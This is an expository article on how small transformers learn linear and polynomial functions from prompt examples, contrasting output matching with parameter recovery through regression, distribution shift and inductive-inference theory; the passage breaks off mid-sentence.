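# Learning a function from examples in context: matching its outputs versus recovering its parameters

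## Learning a function from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to take on a new task from examples in its prompt. For example, a large language model given the text "perro → dog, gato → cat, caballo →" will very probably continue with "horse", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate Spanish. The prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output.

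Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into the prompt and had the model complete the next one. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, needed thousands of examples and further training that changed the weights. GPT-3 did well on many language tasks without fine-tuning. A footnote left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples or only recognised a pattern it had met in training.

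This is hard to settle with ordinary language because nobody has a full list of the tasks in the training text. Some researchers therefore turned to numerical functions, where they choose every task and know every right answer. Even there, "learning the function" can mean either predicting outputs well for new inputs like those in the model's training or finding the numbers that define the function. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) drew this distinction explicitly in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*.

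### Functions, prompts and parameters

In these experiments a prompt is a list of inputs, each followed by the output of some function f, with one last input at the end:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

The k pairs are the context, and the last input is the query. The model has to predict f(x_query). The prompt includes some values of f but not its formula.

The function comes from a function class, a set of functions of one form. All straight lines f(x) = ax + b make up such a class, and the numbers a and b are the parameters that pick one line out of it. (Machine-learning papers often call the numbers inside a model its parameters too. The word "weights" keeps the two apart.)

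Suppose the context consists of the points (1, 5) and (3, 11), and the query is 10. The output rises by 6 while the input rises by 2, so a = 3. Substituting the first point gives 5 = 3·1 + b, so b = 2. The function is f(x) = 3x + 2, and f(10) = 32.

A cruder method copies the output of the context input nearest to the query. For a query of 10, the nearest input is 3, so the method returns 11, an error of 21. For a query of 3.1, it also returns 11, but the true output is 11.3, so the error is only 0.3. Testing the two methods only on queries close to the examples would therefore show little difference between them.

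A single point would not have determined either parameter, because (1, 5) lies on 3x + 2, 5x and infinitely many other lines. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, who trained transformers on this class of functions, therefore left the first two predictions in each prompt out of their error scores.

### Least squares, ridge regression and error

Least squares is the standard procedure for computing parameters from data. It chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the observed outputs and the fitted ones. For a line, that means minimising

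Σ (yᵢ − axᵢ − b)²

over a and b. With the two points above the sum falls to zero at a = 3 and b = 2 and nowhere else. When there are fewer examples than parameters, many choices bring the sum to zero, and a common convention takes the one whose squared parameters have the smallest total. Given (1, 5) alone, that choice is a = b = 2.5.

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ(a² + b²), to the sum before minimising it. The penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, more strongly for larger λ. With λ = 1, the same two points give a ≈ 2.94 and b ≈ 1.41, and the prediction at 10 drops from 32 to about 30.8. On clean data, the penalty makes the prediction less accurate. But when the outputs contain random noise, least squares fits the noise along with the function, and a suitable penalty improves the predictions on average.

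Both procedures take a set of examples and a query and return a prediction, which is all the prompt format requires. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) therefore points out that least squares counts as an in-context learner for linear functions. Unlike least squares, the transformer's procedure is produced by training rather than written down by a person, so researchers have to find out what it is.

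The usual score for predictions is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predictions and true outputs. It depends on the scale of the outputs, so an MSE of 4 is poor when outputs are around 1 and excellent when they are in the hundreds. Normalised MSE corrects for this by dividing the MSE by the mean squared output. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always predicts zero scores 1.

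### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents each item in the prompt, whether a word fragment or a number, by a vector called a hidden state. In the small models used in these experiments, this vector often has 256 entries. Each layer in a stack computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so a quantity present at the start can pass through the whole stack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes in-context learning as a process in which the weights are frozen and only the hidden states change as the model processes the prompt. Any information about the function that the model gets from the examples must therefore be in the hidden states.

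Information moves between positions through attention. At the query's position, for example, the model computes a score zⱼ for each position j in the prompt and converts the scores into shares:

share of position j = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ)

The shares are positive and add up to 1. The model also computes a vector for each position from its hidden state, and attention outputs the average of these vectors, weighted by the shares. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores are 5 and 0, the shares are 0.993 and 0.007, so the second position contributes almost nothing to the average. Papers call the shares "attention weights", but the model computes them afresh for every prompt, while its trained weights stay fixed.

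A layer usually runs several such averages in parallel, in units called attention heads. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the prediction at the third input depends on that input and the first two pairs. A single pass through the prompt therefore yields a prediction for every context length.

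In the standard architecture, as *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) describes it, the model normalises the final hidden state before a decoder turns it into a prediction. The common form of normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a scale and an offset fixed in training. Before the scale and offset, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The decoder therefore receives a vector of limited size, however large the numbers were before normalisation.

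### Training distributions and shifts

To generate training prompts, an experimenter must choose a probability distribution over inputs and another over functions, which in practice is a distribution over the functions' parameters. For each prompt, the experimenter draws one function and a set of inputs, then computes the outputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher, who study polynomials, draw both the inputs and the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1.

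The support of a distribution is the set of things it can produce. The line 3x + 2 belongs to the class of straight lines, but it is outside the support of that training distribution because neither 3 nor 2 falls between −1 and 1. It would therefore never appear in training. The support of a normal distribution, or bell curve, includes every real number, but values far from the centre are so rare that training hardly ever includes them.

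The distribution of test prompts can differ from that of training prompts in the inputs, the query or the function. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett call these changes covariate shift, query shift and task shift. Here, covariate shift is called input shift and task shift is called function shift. The table gives an example of each kind of shift for a model whose training inputs and parameters all lay between −5 and 5.

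| Shift | What changes at test time | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | All inputs, in the context and the query | f(x) = 3x + 2, context inputs 20 and 30, query 25 | 77 |
| Query shift | The query alone | f(x) = 3x + 2, context inputs 1 and 3, query 10 | 32 |
| Function shift | The function's parameters | f(x) = 40x + 2, context inputs 1 and 3, query 2 | 82 |

Least squares gives the exact answer in every row, because two noise-free points determine a line wherever they lie and however steep it is. It isn't trained, so its accuracy doesn't depend on a training range. A transformer's answer depends on the procedure it learned in training.

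### The first experiment with linear functions

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett credit the start of this line of research to Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, whose definition of success later papers took over. A model M in-context learns a function class up to an error ε if

E[ loss( M(P), f(x_query) ) ] ≤ ε

where P is a prompt, E is the average over prompts drawn from a stated pair of distributions, and the loss is typically the squared error. Since the condition concerns an average, a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on rare prompts. It also holds only relative to the chosen pair of distributions, so the same model may pass with one pair and fail with another. The parameters of f do not enter the formula except through the output they produce.

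The main experiment used linear functions with 20 parameters and no constant term, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, where x₁ to x₂₀ are now the coordinates of a single input. Garg and colleagues drew every parameter and every coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is a sum of 20 products, each with a mean square of 1, so its mean square is 20. They divided their squared errors by 20 to put them on the normalised scale, where always answering zero scores 1.

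Their transformer followed the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. It started from random weights and was not trained on any text. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, or about 32 million functions in all. For every input in a prompt, the model had to predict the output from the pairs before it. To speed up training, the researchers began with 11 pairs per prompt and inputs with only 5 nonzero coordinates. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs, until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

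GPT-3 has some 18,000 times as many weights as this small transformer. Large language models are also trained to predict text from the internet, whereas the small transformer was trained only on in-context regression. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) calls language models' ability to pick up tasks from examples surprising because nobody explicitly trained them on those tasks. Garg and colleagues left open how far their findings carry over to language models.

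They then tested the model on new functions and inputs from the same two distributions:

| Examples in the context | Transformer, normalised error | Least squares, normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.0006 | 0 |

Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples because it then has 20 equations for 20 unknowns. With fewer examples, no method can recover the function exactly. The expected error of least squares with k examples is 1 − k/20, or one half at ten examples, and the transformer stayed close to that curve. At 20 examples the transformer still had a normalised error of 0.02, which means it typically missed by about 14% of the typical size of an output. At 40 examples it missed by about 2.5%. Averaging the outputs of the nearest examples, the more general form of the copying method, did far worse.

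The model could not have done this by storing its training functions. Garg and colleagues calculated that if a model made its predictions using the closest of 32 million training functions to each test function, its expected normalised error would be about 0.2, several hundred times the transformer's error at 40 examples. They also trained a transformer on only 10,000 different functions. The best stored function would then give an error of about 0.5, but the transformer came close to the original model's accuracy. It therefore computes something from the context that works for functions it was not trained on, at least when they come from the same distribution as its training functions.

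Training small transformers from scratch on functions of a known class has since become the standard way to study in-context learning. According to Naim, Bolte and Asher, such models are also coming into practical use, notably for making predictions from tables of data, where users supply their own examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. A user's data may differ from the training data, and a low average error on the training distributions does not guarantee a low error on such data.

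## The two definitions and what each demands

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher called the two senses of learning a function in context ICL1 and ICL2 (ICL stands for in-context learning). By their 2024 definition, a model has ICL1 for linear functions if its expected error is close to zero when the test inputs and parameters come from the training distributions. Garg and colleagues' definition, which bounds the average error over prompts, is of this kind. ICL2 requires the model to specify the parameters a and b of f(x) = ax + b from the points in the prompt. In plainer terms, ICL1 is output matching and ICL2, as defined in 2024, is parameter recovery.

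A program could specify a and b by printing them, or it could compute them on the way to a prediction without showing them. The transformers in these experiments output only one number, the prediction at the query, so they cannot print a and b, and the evidence about parameter recovery was indirect. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher reasoned that a model using linear regression on noise-free examples would estimate a and b exactly, and so be as accurate outside its training range as inside it. Their models' errors grew steeply outside the range, so they concluded that none of the models had ICL2.

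The errors rule out a model that finds the parameters and applies them correctly at every query, but they don't show which step fails. Suppose a program computes a and b by least squares, predicts ax + b, and then cuts off every prediction at −30 and 30. If inputs and parameters lie between −5 and 5, no output exceeds 5·5 + 5 = 30 in absolute value, so the cut-off never takes effect and the program makes no errors. Given examples of f(x) = 3x + 2 and a query of 20, which is outside that range, the program recovers both parameters exactly but returns 30 instead of 62.

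Naim, Fouilhé and Asher also found that attention in the last layer of their model was spread almost evenly over nearly the whole context. They argued that a model using the form of a straight line would not need so many points. This argument is weak because least squares also uses every pair it receives. They left the more direct method, searching the hidden states layer by layer, to future work.

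In their conclusion, they also describe the failure as not learning the class form, f(x) = ax + b. Learning the form differs from finding the right parameters. In the earlier example, ridge regression fitted the points (1, 5) and (3, 11) with the line 2.94x + 1.41, which has the correct form but the wrong value for both parameters.

### The revision of 2026

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Naim, Bolte and Asher replaced the informal wordings with formal conditions. With M(P) again the model's prediction on a prompt P, x the query and ε a fixed tolerance, the conditions amount to the following:

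- ICL1: |M(P) − f(x)| ≤ ε when the function and all the inputs come from the training distributions.
- ICL2: |M(P) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every function f in the class, every query x and every context that determines f.

Values at two different inputs are enough to determine a straight line, and values at d + 1 different inputs are enough to determine a polynomial of degree d. The revised ICL2 involves no probability distribution, so "distribution-independent accuracy" is a fitting name for it.

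The 2024 definition of ICL2 concerned what the model had worked out from the examples, but the 2026 definition drops the parameters and concerns only the predictions. This changes the meaning, since least squares with a cut-off at 30 meets the 2024 definition and fails the 2026 one. The revised definition does fit the evidence, because a large error outside the training range directly refutes distribution-independent accuracy, with no assumption about what happens inside the model. But "failed ICL2" in the 2026 paper no longer implies that the model did not find a and b.

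ICL1 has also changed, and its condition now applies to each draw instead of the average. The best-known figure for the simplest models of Naim, Bolte and Asher is a mean squared error of 9 × 10⁻⁶ on straight lines. A model could have that mean squared error if it predicted perfectly on all but one prompt in a million and had an error of 3 on that one. The experiments measure averages, so they support the 2024 wording of ICL1 better than the 2026 wording.

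Taken literally, the condition on each draw also depends heavily on the training distribution. If parameters and inputs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the condition covers a limited set of lines and queries. The support of a normal distribution includes every real number, so for a model trained on normal draws, the condition would cover every line and query, making ICL1 almost the same as ICL2.

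### Four achievements

The two papers touch on four things a model might achieve. It might be right in distribution, meaning on functions and inputs like those in training. It might be right everywhere, meaning for all functions in the class and all queries. It might hold the parameters internally and use them to make its predictions. It might also be able to state the parameters. Simple programs for straight lines, working in exact arithmetic, show that it is possible to achieve some of these without the others. The training range in the table is again −5 to 5.

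| Program | Right in distribution | Right everywhere | Holds a and b and predicts from them | States a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, printing a, b and the prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least squares, cut off at −30 and 30, printing only the prediction | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum of two outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Least squares for printing a and b, nearest example for the prediction | No | No | No | Yes |

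The weighted sum needs explaining. Given two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it predicts

M(P) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂, where w₁ = (x₂ − x)/(x₂ − x₁) and w₂ = (x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

For the points (1, 5) and (3, 11) and a query of 10, the weights are −3.5 and 4.5. The prediction is −3.5·5 + 4.5·11 = 32, which is correct. The formula gives the exact answer for every line and every query without computing the slope or the intercept. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they are the same for any other line with examples at 1 and 3.

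Someone watching this program from outside could still work out a and b. A query of 0 gives the prediction 1.5·5 − 0.5·11 = 2, so b = 2. A query of 1 gives 5, so a = 5 − 2 = 3. Any predictor that is right everywhere allows this, because two points on a line determine it. The calculation takes place in the observer's notebook, though, and reveals nothing about how the predictor works. An engineer can likewise hang two weights on a spring, measure its length each time and compute its stiffness, without supposing that the spring contains that number. (If a predictor is not right everywhere, other pairs of queries may give other values of a and b.)

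To show that a model holds the parameters and uses them, researchers would need to find something in its hidden states that varies with the slope *a* across prompts. They would then need to change it and see the predictions shift to a line with the new slope.

Naim, Bolte and Asher tested whether the model had learned a correct rule that was hidden by a limit on the size of its predictions. They trained a model without the final normalisation, which removed the limit, and it still failed outside the training range. They concluded that the standard model is not merely clipping the output of a correct internal rule. But the model without normalisation has different weights. Its failure shows that removing the limit is not enough for training to produce a correct rule, which makes a hidden one in the standard model less likely but does not exclude it.

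### Least squares on a real computer

Naim, Bolte and Asher give least squares as an example of a procedure that satisfies ICL2. This is true in exact arithmetic, where least squares has zero error on noise-free data. But computers keep a limited number of digits, and ICL2 fixes one absolute tolerance for all functions, queries and contexts, so rounding error may exceed it.

A program that knows a = 1 and b = 0.5 exactly can still miss a tolerance of 0.1 when it computes f(x) = x + 0.5, because computers round large numbers. Double precision, the usual number format for scientific computing, keeps about 16 significant digits, and around 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers. For a query of 10¹⁶, the closest it can get to the right answer is 10¹⁶, an error of 0.5. Single precision, a shorter format common in machine learning, has the same problem at a query of about 17 million.

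Ordinary numbers also cause trouble when the examples lie very close together. Suppose a machine that keeps eight significant digits is given examples of f(x) = 3.14x + 2 at the inputs 1 and 1.000001. The exact outputs are 5.14 and 5.14000314, but the machine stores the second as 5.1400031. It then computes a slope of 0.0000031/0.000001 = 3.1 and an intercept of 2.04. It predicts 312.04 for an input of 100, but the correct output is 316.

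A better method would not help, because the line 3.1x + 2.04 produces exactly the same stored examples as 3.14x + 2, so any program must return the same prediction for both. The correct outputs at x = 100 differ by 3.96, so the prediction is off by at least 1.98 for at least one of the lines. At x = 10,000, the correct outputs differ by about 400. With sixteen digits instead of eight, the same problem occurs, but only when the two inputs are closer together.

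The proof that transformers fail ICL2 has the same problem. Naim, Bolte and Asher show that a transformer with a final normalisation can only predict values between −B and B, for some bound B. Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds B + ε in absolute value, and there the error is greater than ε. The argument is correct, but the only fact it uses about transformers is that their outputs are bounded. A least-squares program that returns double-precision numbers also has bounded outputs, with a maximum of roughly 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so by the same argument it fails ICL2 over an unlimited domain.

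Taken literally, the 2026 definition cannot be met by any program that computes with a fixed number of digits, so failing it does not by itself distinguish a transformer from least squares. The two differ in where they begin to fail. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher found that the predictions of models trained between −5 and 5 level off near 30, some 300 orders of magnitude below the limit of double precision.

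A more useful definition would measure the error relative to the size of the numbers involved. It would also set a minimum distance between the examples and a maximum distance from them to the query, both relative to the size of the inputs. Least squares in double precision would then pass at any reasonable tolerance, except with numbers near the limits of the format. A transformer whose predictions cannot exceed B would still fail. For example, if the function is f(x) = ax, with examples at x = 1 and x = 3 and a query at x = 2, the right answer is 2a, so the transformer's relative error approaches 100% as a grows.

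### An older distinction between predicting and identifying

Computer scientists drew a related distinction decades before transformers, in the field of inductive inference. Blum and Blum (1973), in *Inductive inference*, began with two situations they wanted to model. In one, a person taking an IQ test is given a few terms of a sequence and must produce the next. In the other, a physicist looks for the law behind a growing set of experimental results, given as pairs (x, y).

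In the usual mathematical version, the unknown f is a computable function, one that some program can calculate, from the natural numbers to the natural numbers. A learner, itself a program, receives f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and responds after each value. Three criteria of success matter here:

| Criterion | Response after each value | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Next value (NV) | A guess at the next value | Only finitely many guesses are wrong, and the learner returns a guess on every possible sequence |
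| Explanation (EX) | A program | From some point on, the response is always the same program, and it computes f |
| Behaviourally correct (BC) | A program | From some point on, every program computes f, though it may be a different program each time |

E. Mark Gold introduced the EX criterion in 1967 under the name "identification in the limit", and Jānis Bārzdiņš formulated the NV and BC criteria. John Case and Carl Smith named EX and BC in 1983. Under EX, the learner does not have to detect when it has reached its final program, and in general no algorithm can determine whether it has.

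Researchers compare the criteria by asking which collections of functions a single learner can handle. By this measure, next-value prediction (NV) is the hardest of the three. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994) state in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines* that every collection learnable under NV is learnable under EX, and every collection learnable under EX is learnable under BC, but neither converse holds. Balbach (2020), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, gives a computer-checked proof that BC covers strictly more than EX.

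Naming a program for f can be easier than guessing its next value. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) give the example of self-describing functions, whose first value f(0) is the code number of a program that computes f. An EX learner can output f(0) every time and be right from the start.

No NV learner can learn all of these self-describing functions. Given any such learner, one can write a program whose first output is its own code number and whose every later output is the learner's guess plus 1. (A standard theorem of computability guarantees that programs can refer to their own code.) This program computes a self-describing function, and the learner is wrong about every output after the first. The construction requires a learner that always returns a guess, since otherwise the program could run forever waiting for one. A learner that predicts by running program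 number f(0) doesn't meet this requirement, because on some sequences that program never finishes and the learner returns nothing.

The order changes if a predictor may return nothing on some sequences. Case and colleagues report a result by Kārlis Podnieks that such predictors, if they are eventually always right on the target function, can handle exactly the collections learnable under BC. Running the latest program on the next input turns programs into predictions. In the other direction, a program can store the values seen so far and run the predictor from there, treating the predictor's own guesses as further data. If the stored values extend past the predictor's last mistake, this program is correct for the whole of f. As with computing a and b from two queries, the program comes from the predictor's behaviour and need not exist inside it.

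The reason NV is harder than EX does not apply to straight lines, because calculating ax + b always finishes, so anyone who has the parameters can predict at once. In the general theory, the obstacle is computational. Belot points out in *Mechanical Turkeys* that if computational limits are ignored, an agent can always succeed in extrapolating binary sequences from a countable family by listing the possibilities and predicting with the first one that fits the data so far.

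The criteria also use no probability distribution. A learner must succeed on every function in the collection, so even next-value prediction is closer to the 2026 version of ICL2 than to ICL1. One large difference is that these learners may make any finite number of mistakes and keep receiving data, while a transformer has to predict from the context it is given.

The distinction between EX and BC does carry over. Two different contexts can both determine 3x + 2. A model might arrive at the same internal description of the line from both, as an EX learner settles on one program, or it might process them in unrelated ways and be right each time, which is closer to BC. Only the first would be parameter recovery in the 2024 sense, and we could not distinguish the two from predictions alone. Inductive inference also has a counterpart to being right almost everywhere, in which the final program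 may be wrong on finitely many inputs. Blum and Blum showed that allowing these errors makes more collections learnable under EX.

### The case for output matching

The best argument that a model can predict well without finding the parameters comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), he advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards a specific one, because the available data may be enough for only the specific one. For example, sorting points into two groups requires only the boundary between the groups. Estimating how the points in each group are distributed would also give a boundary, but it takes far more data.

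In-context learning offers a similar choice between predicting accurately for functions like those in training and the more general problem of predicting accurately for all functions. With noisy data, solving the general problem can make predictions worse for functions like those in training. Suppose f(x) = ax, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The context has one example, at x = 1, whose output includes noise with variance 1. Least squares estimates a as the observed output. At a query of 1, its mean squared error is 1, the same as always predicting zero. Ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates a as half the observed output, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.5.

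Ridge regression does better because its penalty suits the values of a that are common in training. For a = 10, which training would practically never produce, its mean squared error is (1 + 100)/4 ≈ 25, while that of least squares is still 1. A model that learned to halve the output would predict better than least squares on the training distribution, but it would be further from distribution-independent accuracy.

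A result from inductive inference also shows how a learner can predict without choosing a hypothesis. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a method by Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds for predicting functions from a numbered list, where every function's values are all 0 or 1. The method considers the functions in successively larger blocks. Within a block, it predicts the value given by most of the functions that fit the data so far, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

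If the true function is the millionth on the list, the majority vote makes at most about 80 mistakes, while predicting with the first function that fits could lead to up to a million. The majority vote does this without having to identify the true function. A learner that must name a program can also keep its changes of mind to a small multiple of log n when the true function is nth on the list, provided that it may name programs outside the list.

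Vapnik's advice makes sense when data are scarce or noisy. In the experiments of Naim, Bolte and Asher, however, the contexts are noise-free and determine the function completely. Least squares can therefore solve the general problem of recovering the parameters without losing any accuracy on the specific problem of predicting outputs. In this setting, a lack of information in the examples cannot explain why a model only matches outputs.

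The advice also assumes that users know which specific problem the predictor solves. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher object that users typically do not know the training distribution of the models they use. Without that knowledge, users cannot tell whether their own functions and queries fall within the range where output matching is good enough. The prediction itself does not show this, since it is a single number either way.

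## When low prediction error fixes the parameters and when it does not

We can learn more about a predictor from its average error over many queries than from a single prediction. For linear functions, a short formula relates that average to the parameter error.

Let the true function be f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and suppose that the predictor has the same form, with estimated parameters ŵ. At an input x it misses by (ŵ − w)·x. Squaring the miss and averaging over the inputs gives

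E[((ŵ − w)·x)²] = (ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w), where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Σ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. When the inputs have mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. With two inputs and parameter errors δ₁ = ŵ₁ − w₁ and δ₂ = ŵ₂ − w₂, the right-hand side is Σ₁₁δ₁² + 2Σ₁₂δ₁δ₂ + Σ₂₂δ₂².

If the outputs also contain noise whose mean is zero for every input, the noise adds its variance to every predictor's error and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Mourtada and Rosasco (2022), in *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design*, describe this as a case of Pythagoras' theorem. The noise is uncorrelated with the difference between the prediction and the noiseless output. Being uncorrelated is the statistical counterpart of being at right angles, so the mean squares of the two add.

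The formula also covers lines with an intercept b, if we treat b as the parameter of an extra input that always equals 1. For inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the MSE of a predicted line is (â − a)²/3 + (b̂ − b)². An MSE of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which Naim, Bolte and Asher report for straight lines, would mean a typical slope error of at most about 0.005.

### Directions in which the inputs hardly vary

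The matrix Σ has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each direction is the mean square of the inputs along it. The smallest and largest eigenvalues bound the error:

λ_min |ŵ − w|² ≤ error ≤ λ_max |ŵ − w|²

Dividing the left-hand inequality by λ_min shows that the squared distance between ŵ and w is at most error/λ_min. In the main experiment of Garg and colleagues, the 20 inputs were independent with variance 1, so every eigenvalue was 1 and a linear predictor's prediction error would equal the squared distance.

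When λ_min is zero, the inputs never vary in some direction v. Adding any multiple of v to ŵ changes no prediction, so infinitely many parameter vectors have zero error. For instance, if a data set contains the same temperature in two columns, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output, and no amount of data can determine w₁ and w₂ separately. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) excludes this case and cases close to it from its theorems.

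The close cases are easy to overlook because the parameters are still unique in theory. Suppose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The true parameters are w = (1, 1) and the estimate is ŵ = (2, 0), so the parameter errors are 1 and −1. The formula gives a prediction error of 2 − 2ρ, while the variance of the target is 2 + 2ρ.

| Correlation | Error of ŵ | Variance of the target | Normalised error |
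|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.99 | 3.98 | 0.02 | 199 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the two inputs are nearly equal, so 2x₁ is nearly the same as x₁ + x₂. An experimenter who saw a normalised error of 0.005 might well conclude that the predictor had found the function. But at a correlation of −0.99, the same predictor's error is 199 times that of always answering zero.

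An estimate with lower prediction error can even be farther from the true parameters. At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate (1.1, 1.1) has an error of about 0.04, twice that of (2, 0), although its squared distance from the true parameters is 100 times smaller. This happens because the eigenvalues are 1.99 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.01 in the direction (1, −1), and the estimate (2, 0) is wrong only in the second direction, where the inputs hardly vary.

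Going from the first row of the table to the last is an input shift. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, use the same formula for such a shift, replacing Σ with the covariance matrix of the test inputs. They also find that when the examples are noisy, the estimator with the best worst-case error is a linear transformation of the best one for the original inputs. Computing that transformation requires the covariance of the test inputs, so when noise prevents an exact answer, the best estimate of the parameters depends on which inputs need predictions.

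Shifting only the query has a similar effect. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) restates a standard error bound for least squares at a single query, which depends on the query's direction through the inverse of the context's Σ. In noisy contexts with a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the least-squares prediction is 199 times as large at the query (1, −1) as at (1, 1). Better training would not remove this limit, because it comes from the information in the context.

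### Identifiable within a class

Statisticians call parameters identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, which depends on both the function class and the inputs. For example, the values of a polynomial of degree at most n at n + 1 different inputs determine its coefficients. If two such polynomials agreed at all n + 1 inputs, their difference would have n + 1 roots, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n roots, so the two must be identical.

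Infinitely many functions outside the class pass through the same points. Given (1, 5) and (3, 11), the function

3x + 2 + c(x − 1)(x − 3)

fits both examples for every value of c. At a query of 10 it equals 32 + 63c. The answer 32 is correct if f is a straight line, but the two points do not show that it is one.

More data from the same range does not remove this dependence. Suppose a predictor matches the true function at every input between −1 and 1. If both are polynomials, they are equal everywhere, but if the predictor can be any continuous function and the true function is 3x + 2, the predictor could equal 3x + 2 up to x = 1 and stay at 5 for all larger x.

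Small errors also guarantee less than zero error does. A cubic that stays within 0.01 of the true cubic between −1 and 1 can differ from it by 0.26 at x = 2 and by 39.7 at x = 10. This happens when the difference is 0.01(4x³ − 3x), a scaled Chebyshev polynomial, and no cubic with the same bound on the interval grows faster outside it. So a predictor can have the right form and approximately the right parameters and still make large errors far from the examples.

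For some classes, the parameters are never identifiable because different parameters define the same function. One example is the class of functions computed by small neural networks, on which Garg and colleagues also trained transformers. A hidden unit that computes 2·max(0, 3x) has different weights from one that computes 6·max(0, x), but their outputs are equal. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. For this class, recovering the parameters can only mean finding one of the equivalent sets. Distribution-independent accuracy doesn't need this adjustment because it concerns only outputs.

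### A predictor that need not belong to the class

The error formula assumed a linear predictor, but a transformer need not be linear. For a fixed context, its prediction is a function g(x) of the query x, and g may curve or level off even when every training function is linear.

Part of the formula survives. Let ŵ·x be the linear function closest to g in mean squared error, and let r(x) = g(x) − ŵ·x be the remainder. Then

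E[(g(x) − w·x)²] = (ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) + E[r(x)²]

There is no cross term, because any linear pattern left in r would have allowed a closer linear fit. A low error still means that ŵ is close to w when λ_min is not small, and that the remainder is small on average. But both conclusions hold only for the distribution of queries over which the error is low. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that the coefficients of the best linear approximation can change when the distribution of inputs changes.

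Suppose the least-squares program with a cut-off at −30 and 30 is given examples of 3x + 2. For queries between −5 and 5, its predictions lie on a line with slope 3 and intercept 2. For queries between 20 and 30, it always returns 30, so the best-fitting line has slope 0 and intercept 30. The implied parameters depend on the queries, although the program computes the same a and b each time.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether a model's predictions for each context lie on a line. If they do, an MSE of 9 × 10⁻⁶ for queries between −1 and 1 limits the typical error at a query of 10 to about 0.05. A much larger error at 10, with the context still drawn as in training, would show that the predictions do not lie on a line.

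Training has no direct influence on what happens outside the training range. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, write the loss for prompts with up to p examples as

E[ (1/(p + 1)) Σᵢ (M(Pⁱ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))² ], with i running from 0 to p

Here Pⁱ is the part of the prompt containing the first i examples and the next input. E is the average over functions and inputs from the training distribution.

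Suppose a model trained on inputs between −1 and 1 has the lowest possible loss, and we alter it to answer 7 whenever the prompt contains an input above 1. No training prompt contains such an input, so the loss is unchanged and the altered model also has the lowest possible loss. More training prompts from the same distribution would not distinguish the two models.

Normal distributions have unlimited support, so the argument applies to them only as a matter of degree. A slope drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 lies beyond ±5 about once in 1.7 million draws. A model that was off by 10 on every such function would add 0.00006 to its mean squared error, so training penalises those errors very weakly.

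Trained transformers do not necessarily fail outside the support. Ordinary least squares and least squares with a cut-off can have the same training loss, and training might arrive at either, depending on the architecture and the training procedure. A sufficiently restricted architecture might allow only one of them, just as a polynomial's values on an interval determine it everywhere. Lin and colleagues describe the general problem, known as underspecification, in which learning procedures can perform almost identically on the same training data but give substantially different results once the environment changes.

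### The predictor with the lowest training loss

On prompts that training can produce, the loss does determine the best prediction. Several functions may be compatible with the examples in a prompt P. If the model answers m, its expected squared error is

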